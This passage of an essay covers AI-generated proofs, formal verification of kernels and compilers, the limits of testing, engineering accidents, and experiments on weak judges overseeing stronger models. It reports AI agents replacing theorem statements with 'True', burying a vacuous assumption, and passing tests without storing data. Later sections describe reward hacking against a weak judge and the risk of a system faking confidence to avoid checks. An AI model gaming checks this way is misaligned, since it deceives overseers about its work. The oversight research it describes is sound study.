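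In December 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and Uday Khankhoje of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a more recent example, on the design of wireless chips. The shapes of a chip's metal parts determine how it handles radio waves, and engineers usually build these parts from standard shapes that they know how to analyse. The researchers instead divided the area into small squares, each either metal or empty. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows about 10¹²⁰ patterns, too many to simulate one by one. The researchers trained a neural network to predict quickly how a pattern would behave, and used it to search for patterns with the properties they wanted.

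The resulting shapes look random. Sengupta said in Princeton's announcement that people can't really understand them, but that they can work better than conventional ones. He also said that human designers still have to correct some of the program's mistakes. The group checked designs by running full simulations and by building and measuring chips.

Unlike Thompson, Sengupta's group knows the physics completely. Maxwell's equations for electric and magnetic fields describe what every square does, and a simulator can predict the effect of removing any square. The group lacks a short explanation of why this pattern works that would let a designer make the prediction without the simulator. There may be no such explanation, if the pattern has no regularity to describe. For a component with a precise specification, the lack of one is a modest loss, because engineers can measure the properties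 they care about. It would matter more if someone needed to adapt the design and had to run the whole search again.

### Whether an unread proof is a proof

A chip only has to work, but many mathematicians expect a proof to be understood as well. Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) disagrees, though he tells his own students that understanding is the goal. He asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He thinks Conrad has in mind a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and says that the proof's existence and the author's understanding are now "clearly two quite different things".

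In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede give a philosophical argument for the older view. They write that a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. In principle, a reader can check it alone, but this requires grasping it, so proofs have to be intelligible and shareable. Mathematicians have long treated formal proofs as the ideal because they deliver certainty, but De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated ones should make mathematicians reconsider what they want from a proof. They propose that it should also give people insight.

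The first part of this argument seems weaker than the second. People who run Lean on the Riemann code at home don't have to take Alpöge's word for it. They do have to trust software, but a reader of a 1,000-page paper has to trust a tired human brain, and De Toffoli and Duede concede that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. A commenter on Persiflage's post adds that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though nobody understands all of it. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that each page of the classification was intelligible to somebody. But then, oddly, the Riemann code would become a proof once enough specialists had worked through its parts, without anyone changing a line of it.

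People who object to calling Alpöge's work a proof have a much better case when they say that something valuable is missing. Mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely for the ideas they expected it to contain, since most of them already believed the hypothesis was true. Alpöge released a proof in the sense of something that establishes a theorem but, as he said himself, not yet one that also teaches people why the theorem holds.

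Thomas Hales puts reliability first, understandably, since the referees of his Kepler proof could not fully certify it. An explanation of something false is also of little use. Alessandro Masullo wrote his draft on the Riemann hypothesis for people to read, but McBurnett reports that about ninety volunteers and their AI agents found 293 statements in it that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

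The obvious objection to Hales is that reliability alone gives mathematicians little to work with, because they reuse methods more than theorems and can't reuse a method from code they can't follow. This objection supports doing more after the check, but not skipping it. The people explaining the Riemann proof benefit from knowing that it is correct. When Rubinstein can't fill a gap in his guide, he knows that it can be filled and which files to look in, whereas Masullo's readers had no such assurance.

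In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao argued that the profession should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls proof *digestion*. This includes explaining and refereeing proofs, and finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof", which he considers the most valuable part. McBurnett quotes his prediction that mathematics will move from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance. Journals and prizes suit a time when proofs are scarce, and few people will spend a year explaining somebody else's theorem if it doesn't help them get a job. Lyons and Solomon had trouble finding younger colleagues to rewrite the classification, which supports Tao's argument.

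One objection is that AI systems may soon digest proofs as well as find them. Claude helped write almost every explanation of the Riemann proof mentioned above, and the mathematician Pavel Etingof and his MIT colleague Slava Gerovitch imagine AI agents that distil a huge library of machine-made mathematics for human readers. If mathematicians gave prizes for the clearest exposition, AI systems might win those too. Tao could reply that such prizes would still leave people better informed than prizes for being first. A more practical difficulty is that digestion is hard to judge. A committee can use a kernel to check whether a theorem has been proved, but somebody has to test readers to find out whether an exposition helped them understand it.

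## Engineered systems: what proof, testing and accidents show

Mathematicians can spend years trying to understand a proof, but engineers have to decide whether an operating system or an aircraft is fit to use, often when no one understands all of it. Occasionally they can prove that a design meets its specification. More often they test it, and if the tests miss something serious, investigators have to work out what went wrong.

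### A proved operating-system kernel

The *kernel* of an operating system is the program that controls a computer's memory and decides which other programs run. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) One fault in it can crash the machine or expose every program's data. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented in *seL4* what they believe was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel meets its specification.

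They described seL4 three times in the proof assistant Isabelle, with more detail each time. The part that chooses which program to run next shows how this works:

1. The abstract specification allows the kernel to pick any program that is ready to run, or to do nothing.
2. The executable specification adds a method. Programs wait in queues according to their priority, and the kernel searches the queues from the highest priority down.
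3. The finished program, in the language C, adds the details of how the computer stores and updates those queues.

Klein and colleagues proved that the second description does only what the first allows, and that the C program does only what the second allows. Anyone who wants to know how seL4 can behave therefore needs to study only the abstract specification, which is about a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation. The proof also shows that the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop.

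These guarantees depended on the compiler, the hardware, the management of the processor's caches, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code all being correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, later proved that the compiled program matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

The C code is 8,700 lines long, and the proof is about 200,000. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools that other projects could reuse.

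### Designing for proof

Most of that effort went into *invariants*, facts that have to stay true whatever the kernel does. For example, an invariant might say that every item in a list points back to the item before it. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and each operation has to preserve all of them. The effort a proof takes therefore depends heavily on how much the parts of a program can interfere with each other.

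To reduce this interference, the team kept as much as possible out of the kernel, including the programs that control devices and the rules for allocating memory. The kernel runs on a single processor and checks for interruptions only at a few chosen points, so its operations rarely overlap. The programmers also avoided some features of C that are hard to reason about. seL4 was still fast. Its most important operation took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly code in a similar kernel.

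Sally Johnson and Ricky Butler of NASA argued in *Design for Validation* that verification is practical only for systems whose designers plan for it. Dijkstra gave programmers much the same advice, and seL4 is probably the best example of a system designed this way.

Later changes to the kernel took more work to prove correct when they interacted with many other parts, as Herbert Simon's account of modules would predict. Adding an operation that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. Another change affected under 5% of the code but altered how the kernel handles permissions, which many other parts rely on. Proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

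The proof also exposed a surprising number of defects. Before the team began to verify the C code in earnest, students and other engineers had found 16 by using it. Verification exposed another 144, bringing the total to about one known defect for every 54 lines. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update. In one case, the hardware used the value 255 to signal that no interruption was waiting, but a line of code checked for zero. Anyone on the team could understand such a mistake once they saw it, but they had missed it because there were thousands of lines to look at.

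Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof shows that seL4 has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the specification is shorter and simpler, so people are more likely to notice its errors.

### Faults around a proved compiler

A faulty compiler can break a program that its author wrote correctly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. If two compilers translate the same valid program and the compiled versions give different answers, at least one compiler must be wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown faults. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

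CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves only as the original program allows. The proof covers the middle of the process, where the compiler rearranges and optimises the program. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes Yang and colleagues, who found faults at this stage in every other compiler they tested but found none in CompCert after about six years of computer time.

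The faults they did find in CompCert lay outside the proof or in its assumptions. Some were in the unproved front end, which reads the program's text. Another came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the fact that one of the processor's instructions has room only for numbers down to −32,768. CompCert could therefore put −44,432 there without violating its specification. The assembler, a separate program, caught the mistake.

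Csmith tested all the compilers in the same way, and CompCert did better in exactly the part that its makers had proved correct. This seems to be strong evidence that proof works where people apply it.

### What AI agents have changed

Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would make formal verification much cheaper, because a language model can try again whenever the checker rejects its proof. AI has already made verification much cheaper, as he predicted. He also wrote that he would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

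| Project | What people verified | Size | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Operating-system kernel, about 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 lines of proof | about 20 person-years |
| CompCert, first version | C compiler | 42,000 lines, including the compiler | about 3 person-years |
| xv6 | Operating-system kernel, 6,657 lines | 1.6 million lines | 2 people, 102 days |
| CompCert4Lean | Translation of CompCert into Lean | 149,000 lines to translate | 1 expert, 6 weeks |

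The last two projects in the table used AI agents. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system used for teaching at MIT. For smaller tasks, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, a program verification benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. Lean FRO (2026) reports that Ilya Sergey used AI to verify a safety check in the programming language Move in 27 working days, compared with an estimate of five or six months without AI.

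AI also lets people verify software that nobody designed for proof, such as xv6. It runs on several processors at once, which the seL4 team had avoided because it makes proofs much harder. Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed almost nothing in xv6 except to fix the faults they found. Their proof also covers the compiled instructions and a detailed model of the processor, while the original seL4 proof stopped at the C code. But they haven't proved that every operation xv6 starts will eventually finish, which the seL4 team did prove for seL4.

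A proof about compiled code removes the need to trust a compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes such a proof for an entire Linux program. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*).

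In the largest effort so far, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, more than ten times the length of the Riemann proof. Claude turned existing tests into specifications, proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail, and found hundreds of faults that earlier testing had missed. Not failing is a weaker property than the one proved for seL4, because a library that returns wrong answers without failing could still pass.

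One of the xv6 faults shows the kind of interaction that people find hard to see. Two parts of the system wrote to the same output device, and each first checked that there was room. Agents had proved each part correct separately, but both parts could check at the same moment, find one free space and try to fill it. The proof of the whole system failed because both parts relied on having sole control of the device. A reviewer who read one part at a time could easily have approved both, as in the example of metres and feet.

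### What agents did not do well

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were good at proofs but "not at all good at" introducing abstractions. When agents specified the file system, they described every operation in terms of raw disk blocks. The specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish. The proofs succeeded after the researchers made the agents describe the disk in terms of files and directories.

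In several other cases, agents spent days producing more and more lemmas without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich concluded that they hadn't fully understood what they were asking for. Each time, they threw away the work and started again with a more precise goal, and three of the problems took three attempts. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

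*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed agents to translate the CompCert compiler and its proofs from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents gave technical direction. But the translation reused abstractions that people had spent years working out, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to find new ones. Agents may well get better at this, but for now someone has to understand a new design well enough to divide it up before agents can verify it.

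People also have to make sure that agents prove the right thing. In the CompCert project, the first audit found that agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with the word "True". Lean would have accepted proofs of them all, since "True" is trivially true. Other agents, rather than people, found the problem by comparing the translation with the original. There is still no formal proof that the translated definitions match the original ones, but for each of more than 18,000 test programs, the two compilers produced identical code at every stage that Wang and colleagues compared.

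A similar problem in xv6 came closer to going unnoticed. One theorem was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it established nothing about saved files. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They found out only when they asked whether all the work was finished. They have since proved a corrected version.

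*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes the general point that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the hard part is now choosing the specification and the model. Their company sells help with this, but the xv6 project supports their claim. To check what its main theorem states, a person would have to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and the official model of the processor, compared with twenty lines for the Riemann hypothesis.

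A missing requirement can also make clever work useless. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed every test.

### How much testing can show

Most software still has not been proved correct, so engineers judge its reliability by testing it. Testing works much less well than one might expect for equipment that can kill people when it fails. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explained why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

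A common target for critical aircraft systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testers would need to run the system for about a billion hours, or 114,000 years on one machine, to see one failure at that rate.

Even a billion hours without a failure would be fairly weak evidence that a program meets the target. If a program fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*λt*). At the target rate of one failure per billion hours, the chance of running for a billion hours without a failure is e⁻¹, or about 37%. Many programs slightly worse than the target would therefore pass too. Reducing the 37% to 5% would take three billion hours of testing.

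With cloud computing, a million simulated copies of a system could together run for a billion hours in six weeks, so this much testing seems less hopeless than it did in 1993. But the simulation would have to include the rare situations that cause failures, in the right proportions, and nobody knows what all of them are. Testers also have to start again whenever they repair a fault, because the repair may have introduced another. Butler and Finelli examined methods that predict reliability from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, and found that these methods also need far too much testing.

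Test conditions can mislead people too. Programmers had tested xv6 only on an emulator, which starts in a different mode from the one the official processor specification requires. On hardware that followed the specification, xv6 would not have handled certain signals from the processor, and testing on that emulator could not have revealed the error.

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

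### Programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped to avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority output. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Testing each version for 100,000 hours takes about 11 years on one machine, or a feasible four days or so on a thousand.

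*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were quite reliable individually, and six never failed. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 130 cases. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once.

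This could have happened without the programmers copying each other. Suppose that 1% of cases are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard cases and on none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on one case in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one case in a million, but they actually do so on one in 10,000, because both fail only on hard cases.

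Supporters of voting criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Extra versions can still help. In the example above, requiring both versions to agree would catch nine failures out of ten. But engineers can't multiply the failure rates together, so they can't use that argument to reach one in a billion.

Adding people helped less than expected because they all found the same things difficult. This is some of the best evidence for a cognitive limit that organisation doesn't remove. The same problem may also apply to AI. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with multiple versions again, now that language models can write them cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, they will probably share even more mistakes than versions written by 27 different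 people.

### The Pentium division fault

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that his computer was getting some divisions wrong. Intel's Pentium chip gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382.

The Pentium divided much as people do in long division, finding one digit of the answer at a time. It chose each digit from a table with more than a thousand entries, using the leading digits of the divisor and the remainder to find the right entry. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. According to Intel, a faulty script had left them out when engineers transferred the table to the chip. Most divisions never used these entries, so the fault was easy to miss.

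Intel estimated that one random division in nine billion would go wrong, and that a typical spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers with the chip, estimated that some users would meet one every 24 days. The estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000, largely because the companies made different assumptions about which numbers people divide. Anyone who estimates reliability by testing has to make a similar assumption about the inputs a system will receive.

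Engineers understood the division method, and one person could have checked the table, so avoiding this fault did not require greater intelligence. A finished Pentium could do over a million divisions a second, so random tests would probably have found an error within hours if another computer had supplied the correct answers at the same speed. Intel found the fault in its own tests, but only after it had begun selling the chip. It eventually offered free replacements and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

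That expense made chip makers willing to pay for proofs, although Dijkstra had pointed out more than twenty years before the Pentium went on sale that nobody can test every multiplication. AMD, Intel's main competitor, had its next division method proved correct by machine, and Intel hired John Harrison, the creator of the proof assistant HOL Light, to verify arithmetic. By 2023 engineers could prove a circuit for high-precision division correct in 7.5 hours of computing, after splitting the problem into cases.

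### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a more serious case, and it is harder to say who understood what. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward, which tends to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

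Both crashes began with a false reading from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The false reading indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS pushed it down. When the pilots pulled the nose up, MCAS pushed it down again.

MCAS did what its requirements specified. Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would quickly recognise the problem and switch off the motor that moves the tail. The company tested this assumption by triggering MCAS in a simulator, but without the false sensor reading that would cause the problem in a real flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out that the same reading also sets off several other warnings. The Lion Air pilots therefore faced a confusing set of alarms that nobody had tested, and the manual did not mention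 MCAS.

Several people knew important parts of this, but it seems no one had put it all together. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and let it act at lower speeds. An international panel of regulators found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it sent to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

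The interaction was well within human understanding. A few engineers and pilots with all the facts and a week to discuss them could probably have found it. Boeing's fix was also simple. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and can't overpower the pilots.

Boeing had commercial reasons not to examine MCAS too closely. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training, and would have owed Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did. A more prominent description of MCAS might have led the FAA to require that training. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

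### Are such accidents normal?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both *interactively complex* and *tightly coupled*. The parts of an interactively complex system can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see. When a system is tightly coupled, one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often.

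His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they reduced the emergency water supply. Each of these problems was minor, but together they caused part of the reactor's core to melt.

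Perrow also argued that safety devices can make a system less safe, because each one adds new interactions. MCAS is a good example. It was meant to make the aircraft handle safely, but it responded to one faulty sensor by putting the aircraft into a fatal dive.

Other researchers think organisation matters more. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, backup systems and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation. Nancy Leveson, who worked on the experiment with 27 programs, also rejects the idea that such accidents are inevitable. She argues that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, and that engineers can look for these flaws systematically.

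The safety record of air travel is a serious problem for Perrow's theory in its strongest form. Airliners have become much more complex since the 1970s, while fatal accidents per flight have fallen greatly. Perrow recognised that aviation was unusually safe, and the reasons he gave included that influential people fly and that crashes are impossible to hide. But if incentives can make such a large difference, complexity and coupling can't determine the accident rate by themselves.

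Perrow's defenders can fairly reply that investigators noticed the engineer's 2015 question because two aircraft later crashed. Engineers at Boeing must have asked thousands of other questions, most of which led to nothing, and the important one was much harder to pick out before the crashes. But Perrow's theory is hard to test, because he gave no way to measure complexity and did not predict how often accidents should occur.

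The critics seem to explain the 737 MAX case better. Boeing could find this interaction without checking every possible one, because what happens when a single sensor fails is one of the most basic questions in aviation safety, and somebody did ask it. Perrow's theory helps explain why the answer was easy to overlook, but it doesn't explain why Boeing had such a strong interest in overlooking it.

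### Limits of cost and limits of understanding

Several of these limits had little to do with intelligence. Intel could have checked its table, and Boeing could have connected a second sensor. For decades, few companies verified their software because proofs took too many years of expert work. AI agents have now removed much of that work, though human designers are no more intelligent than they were in 2009. Greater intelligence also wouldn't reduce the billion hours of testing that Butler and Finelli calculated, because that figure follows from the statistics of rare events. Engineers can avoid that much testing only by examining how the system works inside.

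Cognitive limits are more apparent where people missed something they had no reason to ignore. Twenty-seven programmers had trouble with the same cases, and two experts overlooked an important sentence in a document they had asked for. Agents couldn't finish verifying xv6 until people understood its file system well enough to describe it simply. Someone eventually found the problem in each example, so none of them shows that a design was permanently beyond anyone's understanding.

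Making proofs easier to produce will not necessarily help with mistakes in the requirements themselves. If Boeing had used today's AI agents to try to prove that MCAS met its original requirements, the proof would probably have succeeded, and the software would still have relied on one sensor.

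## Experiments in which weaker judges oversee stronger systems

Researchers test the oversight claim directly by having a person or a weak AI model judge the work of a stronger model. Most of the first experiments, between 2022 and 2024, made the judge weaker by hiding a text from it. Several recent ones rely on real differences in knowledge or ability instead. Help from AI often makes weaker judges more accurate, but the gains are moderate, and some kinds of help make judges less accurate.

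### People judging debates between current models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people recruited online about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, which has far more knowledge of these topics than the participants had, and then chose again.

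In the debate condition, two copies of Claude defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The baseline was *consultancy*, in which a single copy argued for one statement, true or not, and the judge could ask it questions. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

This result is fairly weak evidence. Guessing gives 50%, so the debate group started with an unusually low score and might have improved a little by luck. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the difference between 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be chance. The 57.6% score also isn't clearly better than guessing.

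But two other groups also read debates, before discussing them with other people or with AI models. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups combined, it rose from about 48% to about 59%, which is harder to explain by luck. Debate therefore probably helped, though the judges were still wrong about four times in ten.

Judges had some idea of when they were right. Those who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100 after reading a debate were correct 74% of the time. A vote among several people that gave more weight to confident judges brought accuracy to 65.3%, while letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

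Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to help them than it had to help people. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic, and debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy slightly further. This is weak evidence about stubbornness, because the model may have been following its instructions.

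They also had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer in 16.5% of cases, but gave up a wrong one in only 8.6%. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Adding judges helps much less if they tend to make the same mistakes, as the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

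### Helping people check facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested how accurately people and an AI system could fact-check 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. The AI system, which could search the web, judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online averaged 75.1%, or 80.6% when several people voted on each sentence.

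The AI system was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where it had low confidence. It got 60.5% of those right, while people got 71.3%. When the researchers used people's votes for these sentences and the AI system's answers for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

They then tried nine ways of helping people with the 280 hard sentences. The only one that clearly worked was showing people the AI system's search results and the passages it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. This raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When several people voted on each sentence, this help brought accuracy to 84.5% on the hard sentences and 91.3% overall.

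Showing people the AI system's reasoning and verdict helped them more when the system was right, but misled them when it was wrong. Showing them two opposing arguments, as in a very short debate, made little difference. People seem to do better when an AI system helps them find evidence than when it tells them what to conclude.

After more practice, people averaged 82.7% over the whole set without help, and the selected evidence no longer made them more accurate on the hard sentences. The full assistance, including the verdict and the system's confidence, now made them less accurate. Designers of such a tool would have to keep testing it as both the people and the AI systems change.

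The human contribution can also be small. People judged only 15% of the sentences, and raising accuracy on those from 60.5% to 84.5% corrected about 67 of the 1,918 answers, or 3.5%. If a better AI system were unsure about only 2% of sentences, people could correct at most 2% of the answers this way. The method also relies on the AI system reporting its confidence honestly, because a deceptive system could keep an answer from being checked by reporting high confidence in it.

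### Adding a critic

Carro and colleagues' judges lacked knowledge, whereas Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested AI judges that were worse at solving problems. The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that illustrate a rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid.

A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and the weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. The judge saw the whole problem, and neither copy had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

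| Task | Stronger model, and share it solves alone | Judge, and share it solves alone | Gain from critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | 15.7 |

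The gap in solving ability doesn't predict how much the critic helped. The first pair has the smallest gap and the fourth has the largest, but both gained 14 points. Elasky and colleagues explain the results by two other conditions: the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs where debate failed. For example, gpt-oss-20B checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

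This explanation is based on only five pairs and could be wrong, and the first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used simpler instructions. But it fits Jain and colleagues' finding that people also did worse when they accepted a verdict instead of examining the evidence.

A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of debate, mainly by leading judges to approve fewer wrong answers. Users of this method could therefore skip the later rounds of argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes another alternative, in which the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can check.

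### Training against a weak judge

In all these experiments the stronger model's behaviour was fixed. Developers also use judges to train models, and over many attempts training can reinforce behaviour that the judge wrongly accepts. Learning to exploit the judge's mistakes is a form of *reward hacking*.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the model earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to evaluate the results.

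In the baseline, the model soon learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its solutions got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained with the right answers. That gain over the baseline is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near that peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

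Debate did not work without restrictions. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated mistakes. They think that critics will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers limit them in some way. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic did learn to win with spurious objections.

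The gap in ability was also small. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the model it oversaw never scored much above 75%. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but adding a round in which the model answered the critic offset this.

### The earlier experiments

The recent trials build on a few influential papers. In one from 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether non-experts could answer difficult questions with help from an unreliable AI model. The model's knowledge fell between that of the participants and that of the experts who supplied the correct answers, so researchers call this design *sandwiching*. The participants could question the model but had no expert help. They did better than either they or the model had done alone.

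Debate was less successful at first. Also in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people debates of one or two turns about long stories, and the debates did not significantly improve their answers. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates between people who could read the story. The judges, also people, could see only the passages the debaters quoted, and they were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many mistakes in the consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

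In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. They hid the story from the judges, some of them people and some weaker models. Debate again did better than consultancy, and judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This was encouraging, because more persuasive debaters could also have been more misleading. Persuasion apparently helped the honest side more, at least when that side could quote the story.

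The advantage of debate shrank when judges could read the story themselves. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including some where no text was hidden from the judge, and found weaker and less consistent gains. Elasky and colleagues suggest that part of the earlier benefit came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge reason.

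In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models, including GPT-4, on answers from much weaker ones, about as capable as GPT-2. The strong models usually did better than the weak ones but worse than strong models trained on correct answers. Apparently, a strong model can often work out the intended task from a weaker model's answers and then do it better than the weaker model.

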